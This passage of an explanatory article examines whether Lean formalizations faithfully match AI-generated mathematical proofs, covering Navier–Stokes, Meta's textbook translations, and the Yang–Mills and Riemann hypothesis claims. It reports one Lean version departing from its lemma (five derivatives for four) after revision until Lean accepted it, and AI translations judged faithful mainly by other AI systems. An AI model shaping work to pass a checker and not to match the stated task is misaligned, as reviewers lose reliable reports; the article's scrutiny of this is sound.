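A translator can also leave a question undecided. Mathlib has another function, `Nat.find`, that returns the smallest number with a given property but requires a proof that such a number exists. If the translator uses it and the text contains no such proof, the translation stops. An auditor would want to know about this gap, and a human referee would ask the author to fill it. Referees cannot solve the halting problem either, and they are not expected to supply the missing proof themselves.

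The mismatches between the Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version have a more ordinary cause. Lemma 8.6 clearly states that four extra derivatives are enough, but the Lean version uses five because a convenient lemma did. Repeated revision until Lean accepts the proof explains this difference much better than the theorem does.

Attempts to translate textbooks give stronger evidence that faithful translation is hard in practice. In spring 2026, Meta claimed to have translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Its paper stated that 56% of the target statements in one book had been formalized. Bastounis and colleagues quote Jack McCarthy, who examined that book and could not find a formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mainly with other AI systems, as many step-by-step checkers of written proofs do.

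### Proofs that few people understand

James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that mathematicians had found it very hard to extract any understanding from the manuscript. Gómez-Serrano said that it was not written for humans and did not explain which parts were important and which were routine. He thinks it could advance the field after serious rewriting. According to Hindustan Times, mathematicians were still trying to follow it in late October.

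A formal proof cannot replace such an explanation. A model could translate the Lean proof back into ordinary language, but Bastounis and colleagues point out that someone would then have to check the translation. A mistake in it would not affect the theorem, but could mislead anyone who wanted to reuse the method.

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners published a statement on 11 September criticizing "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group to help it review and share new results. The group has no say in how fast the company pursues them.

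The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October add to what people have to read. If a manuscript has a Lean proof, a reader can accept its main theorem after checking the formal statement, but cannot assume that Lean has checked each lemma as written. People or AI systems can still check the other manuscripts only by reading the argument.

In another case, the reviewers relied mainly on the Lean version. OpenAI announced in October that a model had solved the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium Prize Problem, by showing that a theory used in particle physics is mathematically consistent. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. On 10 November they said they were satisfied, although they wrote that they "do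 not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof. OpenAI had not yet released the written proof, so outsiders could not compare it with the Lean version.

Ten days later, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He published the proof in Lean, with a four-page note warning that his own summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". According to Hindustan Times, Maynard was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. The newspaper's later article says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis. Mathlib already has a formal statement of the hypothesis, so confirming this should be much easier than understanding the proof.
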